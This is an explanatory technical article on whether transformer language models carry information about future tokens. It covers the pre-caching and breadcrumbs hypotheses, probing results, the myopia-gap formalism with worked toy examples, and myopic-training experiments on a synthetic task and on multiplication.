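# The pre-caching hypothesis: why language models carry information about future tokens, and how gradient attribution tests it

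## Look-ahead in transformers and how training could produce it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. During training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next at each point. The model's prediction at each point is scored only on that next token. Yet researchers can often work out some of the tokens beyond it from a trained model's internal state at a single point in a text. This finding is called look-ahead.

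Language models carry information about future tokens, which is puzzling because a model has a fixed amount of computation for each token and no obvious reason to use any of it on tokens beyond the next one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations. The pre-caching hypothesis is that training rewards the model for preparing at one position what it will need at a later one. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the model works only on predicting the next token, and the results happen to be useful later as well. Choosing between them requires knowing how the training signal travels through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

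### What a transformer computes at each position

Consider the sentence "The capital of France is, everyone agrees, Paris". If each word and each comma is one token, "France" is at position 4, the second comma is at position 9, and "Paris" is at position 10.

The transformer turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J-6B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at position 4 into the model's prediction of what follows "France", which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

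Most of the work in a layer happens at each position separately. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at position *i* by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match it against, and the value is the content that a match returns. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output of the head at position *i* is

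$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}$$

so each position receives a weighted average of values, with the weights *a* depending on how well its query matches the keys. The restriction *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask. Position 9 can draw on position 4, but position 4 can't draw on position 9. Look-ahead is therefore never a matter of peeking. If the state at "France" holds anything about "Paris", the model got there from "The capital of France" alone.

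### How the loss at position 9 reaches position 4

The loss is the number that training tries to lower. At position *i* it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and the total is the sum over positions:

$$L=\sum_i L_i,\qquad L_i=-\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

Gradient descent computes how *L* would change with a tiny change in each of the model's weights, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*.

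Each term in the sum concerns a single next token. But $L_9$, the loss on "Paris", does not depend only on the work done at position 9. A head at position 9 may take most of its input from "France", and in that case the chain rule sends a training signal back to the value vector at position 4. Through this one head, the signal is

$$\frac{\partial L_9}{\partial v_4}=a_{9,4}\,\frac{\partial L_9}{\partial y_9}$$

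The value at position 4 receives the gradient at the head's output for position 9, scaled by the attention weight from position 9 to position 4. The key at position 4 receives a similar term. Both gradients then flow back into the earlier layers at position 4, which produced the key and value.

Suppose those earlier layers happen to retrieve a trace of "Paris" when they process "France". This doesn't help position 4 predict "is", but it lowers $L_9$ because position 9 has less left to do, so gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the trace. Ordinary training gives any transformer this gradient path, though whether real models learn much this way is an empirical question. The gradient can also pass through intermediate positions, such as from position 9 to position 7 and then to position 4, and Wu and colleagues write the full gradient as a sum over all such chains.

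In a text of 1,000 tokens, the keys and values at an average position are used at that position and at about 500 later ones. This count doesn't measure how much each later position contributes to the gradient, and many attention weights are close to zero, but it would be odd to assume that the contributions all cancel out.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a training step that changes the computation at position 4 to help position 9 changes it at every other position too. Something the model learns to compute for one position can therefore also appear at another where it has no use. Attention in each layer reads the residual stream as the layer below left it. No attention follows the last layer, so later positions never read the final state at position 4, and that state receives gradient only from $L_4$.

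Researchers can block the training signal from a later position's loss to an earlier position without changing the model's predictions. They use a stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. If they apply one to what position 9 takes from position 4, position 9 still gets the same information, but its loss, $L_9$, no longer influences how position 4 computes that information.

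### Future Lens

Researchers usually describe what a state contains in terms of features. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) defines a feature as a direction in the residual stream at a given layer and position. The feature's value is the inner product of that direction with the state. Researchers can find such directions with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its states on many texts, label each state with some property of the text, and fit a linear formula that predicts the label from the state. They then test the formula on new texts. In work on look-ahead, the label is a token some distance ahead in the text.

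In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that raised the question of why language models carry information about future tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and text from the Pile, GPT-J's training data. They fitted linear probes on 100,000 token positions and tested them on another 1,000, keeping only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. The probes had to predict GPT-J's own later output. For instance, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New" from the state at "in", and the probe has to recover "York" from that same state.

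One linear probe mapped the state straight to the vocabulary. Another predicted the final-layer state one or more positions later, which GPT-J's own output step then converted into a token. The remaining methods transplanted the state into GPT-J while it processed an unrelated prompt, to see whether the model would continue with "New York City". The simplest version used a generic phrase as the prompt. The version that worked best, the learned prompt, used a sequence of ten vectors trained to bring out the original continuation.

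The table gives the accuracy for the token two ahead at layer 14. The ranges span two groups of test cases, those where the last token of the context had fewer than four characters and those where it had four or more.

| Method | Accuracy, token two ahead |
|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 46.9–52.1% |
| Linear probe to the vocabulary | 23.9–26.5% |
| Linear probe to a later state | 24.4–24.9% |
| Generic prompt | 18.0–21.8% |
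| Bigram baseline | 20.1% |

The bigram baseline predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from 900,000 documents. On names that span several tokens, the learned prompt's accuracy declined slowly with distance, from 44% for the token two ahead to 42% for three ahead and 37% for four ahead. Accuracy for the token two ahead also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token, ranging from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

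The learned-prompt figures are less impressive than they look, because Pal and colleagues also gave the patched model the true tokens in between. To produce "York", the model had the transplanted state, the word "New", and everything GPT-J had learned about what tends to follow "New". The linear probes had only the state, and they beat the bigram baseline by about five points. Some of that lead may come from information about the next token. GPT-J predicted the next token correctly from every test state, so a probe could detect "New" in the state and learn that "York" often follows it.

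Pal and colleagues also found that the learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, and took this as a sign that the model encodes later tokens there. But the method is biased toward this result, because later positions can attend to a transplanted state only in the layers above it. A state inserted at the very top can't affect later tokens, whatever it contains.

Later work suggests that language models do look ahead in ordinary text, but only a short distance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) fitted linear probes to one model each from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from overall token frequencies. The probes were trained on only 1,000 texts, so probes with more data might reach somewhat further. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that,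 for a small model that learned an artificial grammar, even nonlinear probes clearly beat chance only on the immediate next token.

The training objective also affects look-ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) uses linear probes from 1 to 20 tokens ahead to compare ordinary next-token models with models trained to predict several tokens at once. The multi-token models mostly show more look-ahead, though they often predict the next token less accurately, and one of them falls below the ordinary model from 12 tokens onwards. The models were fairly small and trained only briefly, but the results suggest that next-token training leaves a network with less information about later tokens than it could hold.

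### What a successful probe establishes

A probe that beats a sensible baseline on new text shows only that the model carries information about future tokens in a form the probe can extract.

For one thing, the probe may have learned part of the task itself, in which case, Wu and colleagues warn, probing overestimates what the state contains. This is the concern about "New" and "York" above. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists it among several reasons a signal about the future might be readable. The state may encode standing facts about a situation from which the future follows, the model may have worked out the consequences at that moment, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct those consequences. More than one of these can be true at once.

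The presence of information also doesn't mean that the model uses it. A position that attends strongly to a word will carry information about that word even if no later computation uses it. Ma and Rui rightly raise this possibility about their own probes on rhyming verse. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but only one of those models relied on it there.

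A later token may also matter for the immediate prediction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and the English indefinite article is a good example. A model about to write "an apple" must choose "an" before it reaches "apple". Kim and Lee (2026) studied this choice in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* They fitted a version of the Future Lens probe to the state just before the article. In the best layers, which were late, the coming word was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen words.

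They then located the direction in that state that encodes whether the coming word begins with a vowel sound, replaced its value with the average for the opposite article, and let the model continue. At the best layer, this switched the article in roughly 84 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The intervention shows that the model uses the information about the later word in this case, which the probe alone could not show.

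### Three separate questions

Kim and Lee's intervention shows that this feature helps to pick the article in the finished model. Experiments that alter a state and observe the output are the right way to determine a feature's function.

Rofin and colleagues observe that interpretability research mostly studies a feature's role in the trained model, which is little help in identifying the gradient signal that made it develop. In the case of "a" and "an", the immediate loss would be enough, because the article is itself the next token and a model that foresees "apple" is better at predicting "an". Losses at later positions may also have contributed, but the result can be explained without them, so it is not evidence for pre-caching. By contrast, a trace of "Paris" at "France" that did nothing to help predict "is" would have to come from the later losses, or from weights that learned to retrieve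 capitals for use at some other position.

Planning requires more than carrying information about a later token. The model must represent that token and choose the tokens before it so as to lead to it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, citing work by Hanna and Ameisen, notes that a strong causal case needs effects on both the later target and the context that prepares for it. Choosing "an" in order to write "apple" comes close to planning over a single word, even though next-token loss could have taught it. The trace of "Paris" is not close to planning if the model would have written "is, everyone agrees" without it, even if later losses trained the model to carry it.

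## Pre-caching and breadcrumbs defined through the gradient

Wu and colleagues define pre-caching as a model "deliberately" computing features for later use, even features irrelevant to its current prediction. With breadcrumbs, the features that most help the prediction at each position are also the ones that most help later predictions, so each position "unintentionally" provides useful information for later ones.

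Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks, which is appropriate because a network has no intentions during training. The word can mean that a computation exists because training rewarded it for lowering the loss at a later position. It can also mean that the computation makes the current position worse at predicting its own next token. Wu and colleagues use it in both ways. Both meanings apply when a network is short of capacity, but a position with spare capacity can prepare for later predictions without making its own any worse, which causes trouble for the formal definitions.

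"Deliberately" can't mean here that the model chooses its words with later words in mind. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that ordinary training uses existing text. Whatever the model predicts at position 5, the token at position 6 stays the same, so the model can't lower its loss at position 9 by steering towards an easier sentence. The essay calls this consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind model may still compute things about the future, either because they help with the current prediction, as with "a" and "an", or because they lower later losses. The argument weakens when a model trains on text it generated, because its own choices then affect what it has to predict.

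### Giving each position its own weights

Because all positions share the weights θ, a single gradient for θ mixes together everything that those weights do. To separate the contributions, Wu and colleagues pretend that each position *i* has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The causal mask means that the loss at position *j* depends only on the copies at positions 1 to *j*:

$$L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j)$$

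where $L_j$ is now an average over the training texts. In the real network all the copies are equal, and a small change to θ makes the same small change to every copy at once. By the chain rule, the effects add up:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}L_j$$

These terms form a grid, with a row for the weights at each position and a column for the loss at each position. Everything below the diagonal is zero, because no position affects an earlier prediction. The terms on the diagonal (*i* = *j*) describe how the weights at a position affect that position's own prediction, and the terms above it (*j* > *i*) describe how those weights affect later predictions. The terms above the diagonal make up the off-diagonal gradient, which is the only part of the training signal that trains the weights at a position to improve later predictions.

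A network with one weight and two positions is enough to see all of this in numbers. Call the weight *t*. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the targets are 0 and 1. Position 1 outputs *t*. Position 2 outputs 2*t* + *t*, where 2*t* comes from its own input and the last *t* is the output of position 1, which it reads much as an attention head would. The loss at each position is half the squared error. With separate copies of the weight,

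$$L_1=\tfrac12 t_1^2,\qquad L_2=\tfrac12(2t_2+t_1-1)^2$$

At *t* = 1, position 1 is too high by 1 and position 2 is too high by 2, which gives the following gradients.

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at position 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight at position 2 | 0 | 4 |

The diagonal adds up to 5 and the off-diagonal part is 2. Ordinary gradient descent uses their sum, 7, while myopic training uses only the diagonal's 5.

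In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) derive the same double sum. They call the diagonal part "prediction" and the off-diagonal part "state", because the off-diagonal part trains the keys and values that later positions read. They see prediction and state as competing for the same vector at each position. The breadcrumbs hypothesis implies that the two hardly compete, because the same features serve both.

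Where one position's computation ends and the next one's begins in the grid is a matter of convention. When position 9 attends to position 4, Wu and colleagues count the multiplication by the key and value matrices as part of position 9. Their myopic models therefore still learn how to look things up at earlier positions, and lose only the training signal that would change what those positions put in the residual stream. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the gradient after the keys and values, which assigns the multiplication to position 4. Taken literally, that is a stricter form of myopic training, since the key and value matrices would learn only from each position's attention to itself. Two myopia gaps are comparable only if the researchers cut the gradient in the same place.

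### Myopic models and the myopia gap

With separate weights, the definition of a myopic model is straightforward. The weights at position 1 minimise the loss at position 1. Those at position 2 minimise the loss at position 2, taking position 1 as given, and so on along the text:

$$\tilde\theta_i\in\arg\min_{\theta_i}L_i(\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_{i-1},\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every } i$$

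The myopia gap is the total loss of the myopic model minus the lowest total loss that any weights can reach. If several sets of weights satisfy the myopic condition, Wu and colleagues use the one with the lowest total loss. The gap can't be negative, because the minimum is over all weights, including those of the myopic model.

Real transformers have tied weights, and there the obvious definition fails. Choosing a single θ to minimise the sum of $L_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$ is just ordinary training, because changing θ also changes what the earlier positions compute. Wu and colleagues instead hold the past fixed and vary only the weights for the present:

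$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

If $\tilde\theta$ is used to process the earlier positions, no other weights would achieve a lower overall loss at the present ones. The same $\tilde\theta$ appears on both sides, so a myopic model is a fixed point but does not generally minimize the total loss.

In the two-position network, let *x* be the weight that processed the past and *y* the weight for the present. The gradient with respect to *y* is

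$$y+2(2y+x-1)=5y+2x-2$$

Setting *x* = *y* = *t* turns this into 7*t* − 2, which is zero at *t* = 2/7. Ordinary training follows the full gradient, 10*t* − 3, and ends at *t* = 0.3.

| Training | Final *t* | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 0.0450 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |
| Myopic | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 0.0408 | 0.0102 | 0.0510 |

The myopia gap is about 0.001. The myopic network does slightly better at position 1 and slightly worse at position 2, and each difference is at least four times the gap.

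Wu and colleagues then restate the breadcrumbs hypothesis as the claim that the myopia gap is small. If it isn't, they say the model is pre-caching. They give no threshold for "small", so in practice the two hypotheses are the ends of a scale.

### How a small gap can hide a large trade-off

The gap is a difference between two totals, so large gains and losses can cancel out. Wu and colleagues separate them into a myopia bonus, what a position gains by ignoring future tokens, and a myopia malus, what later positions lose as a result.

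To see where these come from, take the case of separate weights and start with the best possible model. Fix position 1 at its myopic weights and let all the later positions readjust as well as they can. Then fix position 2 at its myopic weights, let the rest readjust again, and continue to the end of the text. The total loss starts at its minimum and finishes at the loss of the myopic model, so the changes along the way add up to the myopia gap. At step *i*, the losses before position *i* don't change. The loss at position *i* falls or stays the same, because that position now serves only itself. Call this change $c_i$, the bonus. The later losses change by $d_i$, the malus. Fixing some weights can never lower the best total that the others can reach, so the malus is always at least as large as the bonus:

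$$\text{gap}=\sum_i c_i+\sum_i d_i,\qquad c_i\le 0\le d_i,\qquad c_i+d_i\ge 0$$

A variant of the two-position network keeps the weights separate but changes the input at position 2 to 0, so that position 2 outputs only what it reads, $t_1$. The best compromise between targets of 0 and 1 is $t_1=0.5$, with a loss of 0.125 at each position. The myopic choice is $t_1=0$, with losses of 0 and 0.5. Switching from the compromise to the myopic choice changes the loss by −0.125 at position 1 (the bonus) and by 0.375 at position 2 (the malus), which add up to a gap of 0.25.

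Suppose that a position has room for only one feature. In one dataset, it can compute a feature that lowers its own loss by 0.50 or one that lowers a later loss by 0.51. In another dataset, the first feature lowers its own loss and a later loss by 0.50 each, while the second lowers its own loss by 0.49 and the later loss by 0.52. In both datasets, the best model computes the second feature and the myopic model computes the first.

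| Dataset | Bonus | Malus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features compete | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Features overlap | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The two datasets have identical gaps, but the normal model gives up all the improvement this position could have made to its own prediction in the first, and almost none in the second. The first case is pre-caching in the fullest sense, so a small gap supports breadcrumbs only if the bonus is small too.

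The trade-off in the first dataset depends on the model having limited capacity. A reader's comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates this with a model in which one shared component interprets the input and two others use the result to make a first and a second prediction. Training adjusts the shared component to serve both predictions. With unlimited capacity it could serve both fully, but if it is small, it will lose some accuracy on the first prediction to gain more on the second.

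Measuring the bonus directly is hard. The readjustment after each step is a separate optimisation problem, which for a language model means a full training run, and there are about as many of them as there are positions. Wu and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the local myopia bonus, which starts from a particular trained model with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(L_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-L_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\Big)$$

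This is the most that the present predictions could improve if the earlier positions kept supplying exactly what they supply in the trained model. A gain is positive here, but the bonus in the decomposition is negative. To estimate this maximum gain, Wu and colleagues freeze the trained model's weights and train a second network that takes its information about earlier positions from that model. The second network gets the full benefit of past preparation without having to prepare anything itself.

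In the two-position network, normal training ends at *t* = 0.3. If the weight for the past stays at 0.3, the best weight for the present is 0.28, which lowers the total loss from 0.0500 to 0.0490. This drop of 0.001 is the local bonus. In the table above, the local bonus would be large where the features compete and small where they overlap, so Wu and colleagues report it for GPT-2 (0.02) alongside the myopia gap (0.12).

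### When myopic training produces a myopic model

So far a myopic model is one that satisfies a condition, and myopic training is a procedure that leaves out the off-diagonal gradient. It isn't obvious that the procedure leads to the condition. Wu and colleagues prove that it does in a well-behaved setting. Write

$$f(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(x,\dots,x,y)$$

for the total loss when weights *x* process the past and weights *y* the present. Each step of myopic descent computes the gradient with respect to *y* alone, at the point where *x* and *y* both equal the current weights, and then updates both:

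$$\theta^{(s+1)}=\theta^{(s)}-\eta\,\nabla_y f(x,y)\big|_{x=y=\theta^{(s)}}$$

The theorem states that, for some step size η, these updates converge to weights that satisfy the tied myopic condition, provided that *f* meets three requirements. It must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction at least as much as some fixed parabola. It must be smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. And it must be forward-biased. Writing $H_{yy}$ and $H_{xy}$ for the blocks of second derivatives of *f*, this last requirement is that, wherever *x* = *y*, the matrix

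$$H_{yy}+H_{xy}$$

is positive definite, with a bounded ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues.

The first block measures how strongly the gradient for the present weights changes with those weights, and the second how strongly it changes with the weights that processed the past. Forward bias roughly requires the first effect to be larger. The proof uses this condition to show that each update brings any two starting points closer together, so the updates converge to a single point. At that point the gradient with respect to *y* is zero, and strong convexity makes it the minimum over *y*, which is the myopic condition.

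For the two-position network, $H_{yy}$ is 5 and $H_{xy}$ is 2, so the sum is 7 and the theorem applies. With a step size of 0.1, myopic descent takes *t* from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.35, and approaches 2/7, closing 70% of the remaining distance at each step. Forward bias can fail, though. Suppose position 2 subtracts three times what it reads, so that its output is 2*t* − 3*t*. Then $H_{xy}$ is −6 and the sum is −1, although *f* is still strongly convex. The only myopic solution is *t* = −2, and from any other starting point, each step of myopic descent moves *t* further away from it. Ordinary training on the same network still converges, to *t* = −0.5.

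Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers, since earlier positions affect the current one only through attention, while the current position also uses its own feedforward layers. If each position has separate weights, convergence doesn't require forward bias. The weights at position 1 don't depend on any later position, so they converge first. Once they have almost stopped changing, the weights at position 2 converge too, and so on through the text.

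The main obstacle to applying the theorem is its assumption of strong convexity. A strongly convex function has only one minimum, but swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute exactly the same function. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any actual language model. It makes precise the idea that the off-diagonal gradient drives pre-caching, but it doesn't guarantee that myopic training produces a myopic model, or that normal training produces the best one. Because neither training run is perfect, a measured myopia gap also includes any difference in how well the two runs went.

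### Where the definitions run out

Wu and colleagues stress that the losses depend on both the architecture and the data, so breadcrumbs and pre-caching are properties of the two together. The same transformer can show a large gap on one dataset and a negligible one on another. The size of the gap also doesn't show whether later losses produced an individual feature, such as a trace of "Paris" at the token "France". Averaging can also hide a large effect on a few tokens. If preparation lowers the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred and does nothing elsewhere, it adds only 0.01 to the average gap, which would be mistaken for breadcrumbs.

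Spare capacity creates a different problem, because the formal definition can miss pre-caching that doesn't increase the earlier position's loss. Suppose position 1 has an extra weight *s* that doesn't affect its own output, and position 2 outputs *s*, with a target of 1. Every value of *s* is equally good for position 1, so every value satisfies the myopic condition. The definition picks the value with the lowest total loss, *s* = 1, so the formal myopia gap is zero. The local bonus is also zero. But myopic descent sends no gradient to *s*, which stays at its initial value. If that value was 0, the measured gap is 0.5. Normal training would set *s* to 1 purely because of the later loss, which fits the verbal definition of pre-caching. Of these measures, only the gap between actual training runs detects it.

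In the original two-position network, the myopic solution gives position 1 an output of 2/7 when its target is 0. This happens because the weights are tied, so position 1 has to use the positive weight that position 2 requires for its own input. The off-diagonal gradient plays no part in this error. With separate weights, the weight would be 0 at position 1 and 0.5 at position 2, and both positions would reach zero loss with or without myopic training. The whole gap of 0.001 therefore comes from tying the weights.

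Rofin and colleagues call the general phenomenon circuit sharing, and treat it as a separate component when they split the gradient for a feature into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. It fits neither of the two original hypotheses. A feature that appears at a position only because the same weights produce it at other positions, where it is useful, can survive myopic training, so a comparison of losses would count it towards breadcrumbs. But it isn't a breadcrumb, because it doesn't help the prediction at the position where it appears.

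Many features probably help predict both the next token and later ones. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that registers "keys" as plural can use this immediately, in case a verb comes next, and again after "cabinet", where it has to predict "are" rather than "is". Rofin and colleagues call a feature NTP-useless (NTP stands for next-token prediction) if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't compute it. By that definition, the plural feature is useful at "keys", even if it mostly helps with later tokens. The loss on the next token might have produced only a weak version of the feature, which the losses on later tokens then strengthened. In that case, neither "pre-caching" nor "breadcrumbs" describes the feature well, because the next-token loss created it but doesn't account for its strength.

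The relation between the two signals can also change during training. In the two-position network at *t* = 1, the diagonal gradient of 5 and the off-diagonal gradient of 2 both push *t* down. Once *t* falls below 1/3, the output of position 2 is too low and the off-diagonal gradient starts to push *t* back up. At *t* = 0.3 the gradients are 0.1 and −0.1, so they cancel and normal training stops. A measurement early in training would therefore suggest that the same change to *t* lowers both the present and later losses, while a measurement at the end would show that lowering one raises the other. Working out how much each gradient contributed to the final weight requires adding up its effects over the whole of training.

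## Training experiments that block the gradient from later tokens

A more direct approach is to train a model entirely without the off-diagonal gradient and compare it with a normally trained one. Wu and colleagues did this on an artificial numerical task, on multiplication and on ordinary text. This "myopic" training failed almost completely on the artificial task and did much worse than normal training on the harder multiplications. On ordinary text, it made a small model only slightly worse, but the gap grew with model size.

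### Blocking the gradient inside attention

Because positions exchange information only through attention, Wu and colleagues just had to change the attention formula. Write $h_j$ for the residual stream that a layer reads at position *j*, and sg for the stop-gradient. With the scaling factor again left out, the output of a head at position *i* becomes

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\Big(e^{q_i\cdot k_i}\,v_i+\sum_{j<i}e^{q_i\cdot\tilde k_j}\,\tilde v_j\Big),\qquad \tilde k_j=\operatorname{sg}(h_j)\,W_K,\quad \tilde v_j=\operatorname{sg}(h_j)\,W_V$$

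where $Z_i$ makes the attention weights add up to 1. The keys and values with a tilde belong to earlier positions. They are numerically equal to the ordinary ones, so only the backward pass differs.

Take position 9 in the earlier example, where the model has to predict "Paris" and attends to "France" at position 4. Through the value at position 4, its loss sends these two gradients in normal training:

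$$\text{to } W_V:\; a_{9,4}\,h_4^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L_9}{\partial y_9}\qquad\qquad \text{to } h_4:\; a_{9,4}\,\frac{\partial L_9}{\partial y_9}\,W_V^{\top}$$

Myopic training keeps the gradient to $W_V$ and sets the one to $h_4$ to zero. Keys work the same way.

A position's own key and value keep their full gradient, because they serve its own prediction. This is awkward to program, since a transformer processes all positions in parallel and the same value counts as present for one position and past for the next. Wu and colleagues handle it by computing

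$$\tilde Y=A\tilde V+\operatorname{diag}(A)\,(V-\tilde V)$$

where each row is a position and *A* holds the attention weights. The first term treats every value as detached. The second puts back the ordinary value wherever a position attends to itself. In myopic training *V* and $\tilde V$ are equal, so the second term adds exactly zero to the output, but its gradient isn't zero. The attention scores need a similar correction.

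The keys and values for earlier positions don't have to come from the model's own states, so the same code also runs the two networks that Wu and colleagues use for comparison.

| Network | Keys and values for earlier positions |
|---|---|
| Myopic | Its own, computed from detached states |
| Local myopic | Those of a frozen, normally trained model |
| No context | Zeros |

None of this stops circuit sharing, because all positions still use the same weights.

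### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues designed the numerical task so that a small network could hardly do well without preparing in advance. At each of 64 positions the network receives a random number $x_n$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its target is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

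The network only has to copy $x_n$ when the switch is off, but when it is on, the network has to add up $\sin(10x)$ for each of the previous ten numbers. The value of $\sin(10x_n)$ is therefore never useful at position *n*, but it may be needed at any of the next ten positions.

A two-layer transformer could do this in two ways. In the pre-caching algorithm, layer 1 computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position, and layer 2 collects the last ten results and adds them up. In the brute-force algorithm, layer 1 does nothing useful, and layer 2 collects the last ten raw numbers and computes all ten sines itself.

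Wu and colleagues expect brute force to do much worse with the same number of weights, and cite error bounds that grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But those bounds apply to functions in general, and a sum of ten separate sines is easier to approximate than most functions of ten variables. The attention heads probably limit brute force more than the number of weights does. Each layer has only two heads, and each head returns a weighted average in which the ten numbers are already mixed.

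For each of four values of *p*, Wu and colleagues trained one network normally and one myopically on 30 million sequences. They measured the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and divided it by *p* because only a fraction *p* of the positions require a sum.

| Training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
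| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At *p* = 1, a network that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26. At the other settings, a network that copied $x_n$ correctly but answered zero whenever it had to output a sum would have roughly the same loss after division by *p*. The myopic network did no better than this baseline at *p* = 1, and at its best setting, *p* = 0.1, its loss was only 23% lower. The activity of its individual neurons suggests that it had learned a crude version of brute force.

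Linear probes on the normal network showed the pre-caching algorithm layer by layer. Before layer 1, the state at position *n* correlated only with $x_n$. After layer 1, it also held $\sin(10x_n)$, but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2, it also correlated with the earlier sines, and all ten lay along a single direction, as expected if the network stored only their sum.

The probes can't have computed $\sin(10x_n)$ from $x_n$, because they are linear and the correlation between the two values is below 10⁻²⁰. A probe for "York", by contrast, might work by detecting "New".

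At *p* = 0.01, the chance that all of the next ten switches are off is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the sine computed at a given position goes unused about nine times out of ten. The network still learned to compute it under normal training. But copying $x_n$ takes very little computation, so layer 1 had capacity to spare. The experiment shows that training can produce pre-caching even when it is rarely useful. It doesn't show whether this would still happen if pre-caching made the immediate prediction worse.

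Circuit sharing couldn't help the myopic network learn $\sin(10x_n)$, because that feature is useless for the immediate prediction at every position. Rofin and colleagues point out that myopic training gives a model no reason to learn such a feature anywhere. They expect the same problem with many computations that take more than one layer of attention.

### Multiplication and filler tokens

In the multiplication experiment, Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's language model with 124 million parameters. They started from random weights and used ten million examples with numbers of up to eight digits. Each digit was one token, the lowest digit came first, and zeros filled every number up to the same length. With numbers padded to four digits, 62 × 31 = 1922 looks like this:

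2 6 0 0 \* 1 3 0 0 = 2 2 9 1 0 0 0 0

While the network processes the two factors, the next token is either a random digit or a padding zero, and multiplying doesn't help predict either. Any multiplication at those positions helps only to predict the tokens after the equals sign.

Once the answer begins, a myopic network can still use its work on one digit as a breadcrumb for the next, because in long multiplication the column total that gives one digit also gives the carry for the next column.

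Wu and colleagues tested 1,024 problems for each combination of factor lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Both kinds of training gave nearly perfect results when either factor had three digits or fewer, and both failed when the two factors were very long. At lengths in between, normal training was often much more accurate.

| Digits in first × second factor | Normal | Myopic |
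|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 6 × 5 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 7 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 8 × 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

With 1,024 problems per cell, the sampling error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of problems doesn't explain these gaps. The gaps could still vary between training runs.

Accuracy depended on the order of the factors. The normal network solved 99% of 4 × 8 problems but only 51% of 8 × 4 problems, while the myopic network did somewhat better on 8 × 4. This is possibly because positions in the second factor can attend to the whole first factor, which makes them the natural place to start multiplying, and each has less to compute when the first factor is short. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but pre-caching would produce this kind of pattern.

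One experiment tests whether the networks can make use of padding. It limits the factors to five digits and pads them to either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute, and the network doesn't need all its layers to predict another zero.

The normal network did better with the longer padding, reaching an accuracy of 0.99 on 5 × 5 problems and 1.00 on all shorter ones. The myopic network did much worse.

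| Digits | Myopic, padded to 5 | Myopic, padded to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 4 × 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 5 × 4 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

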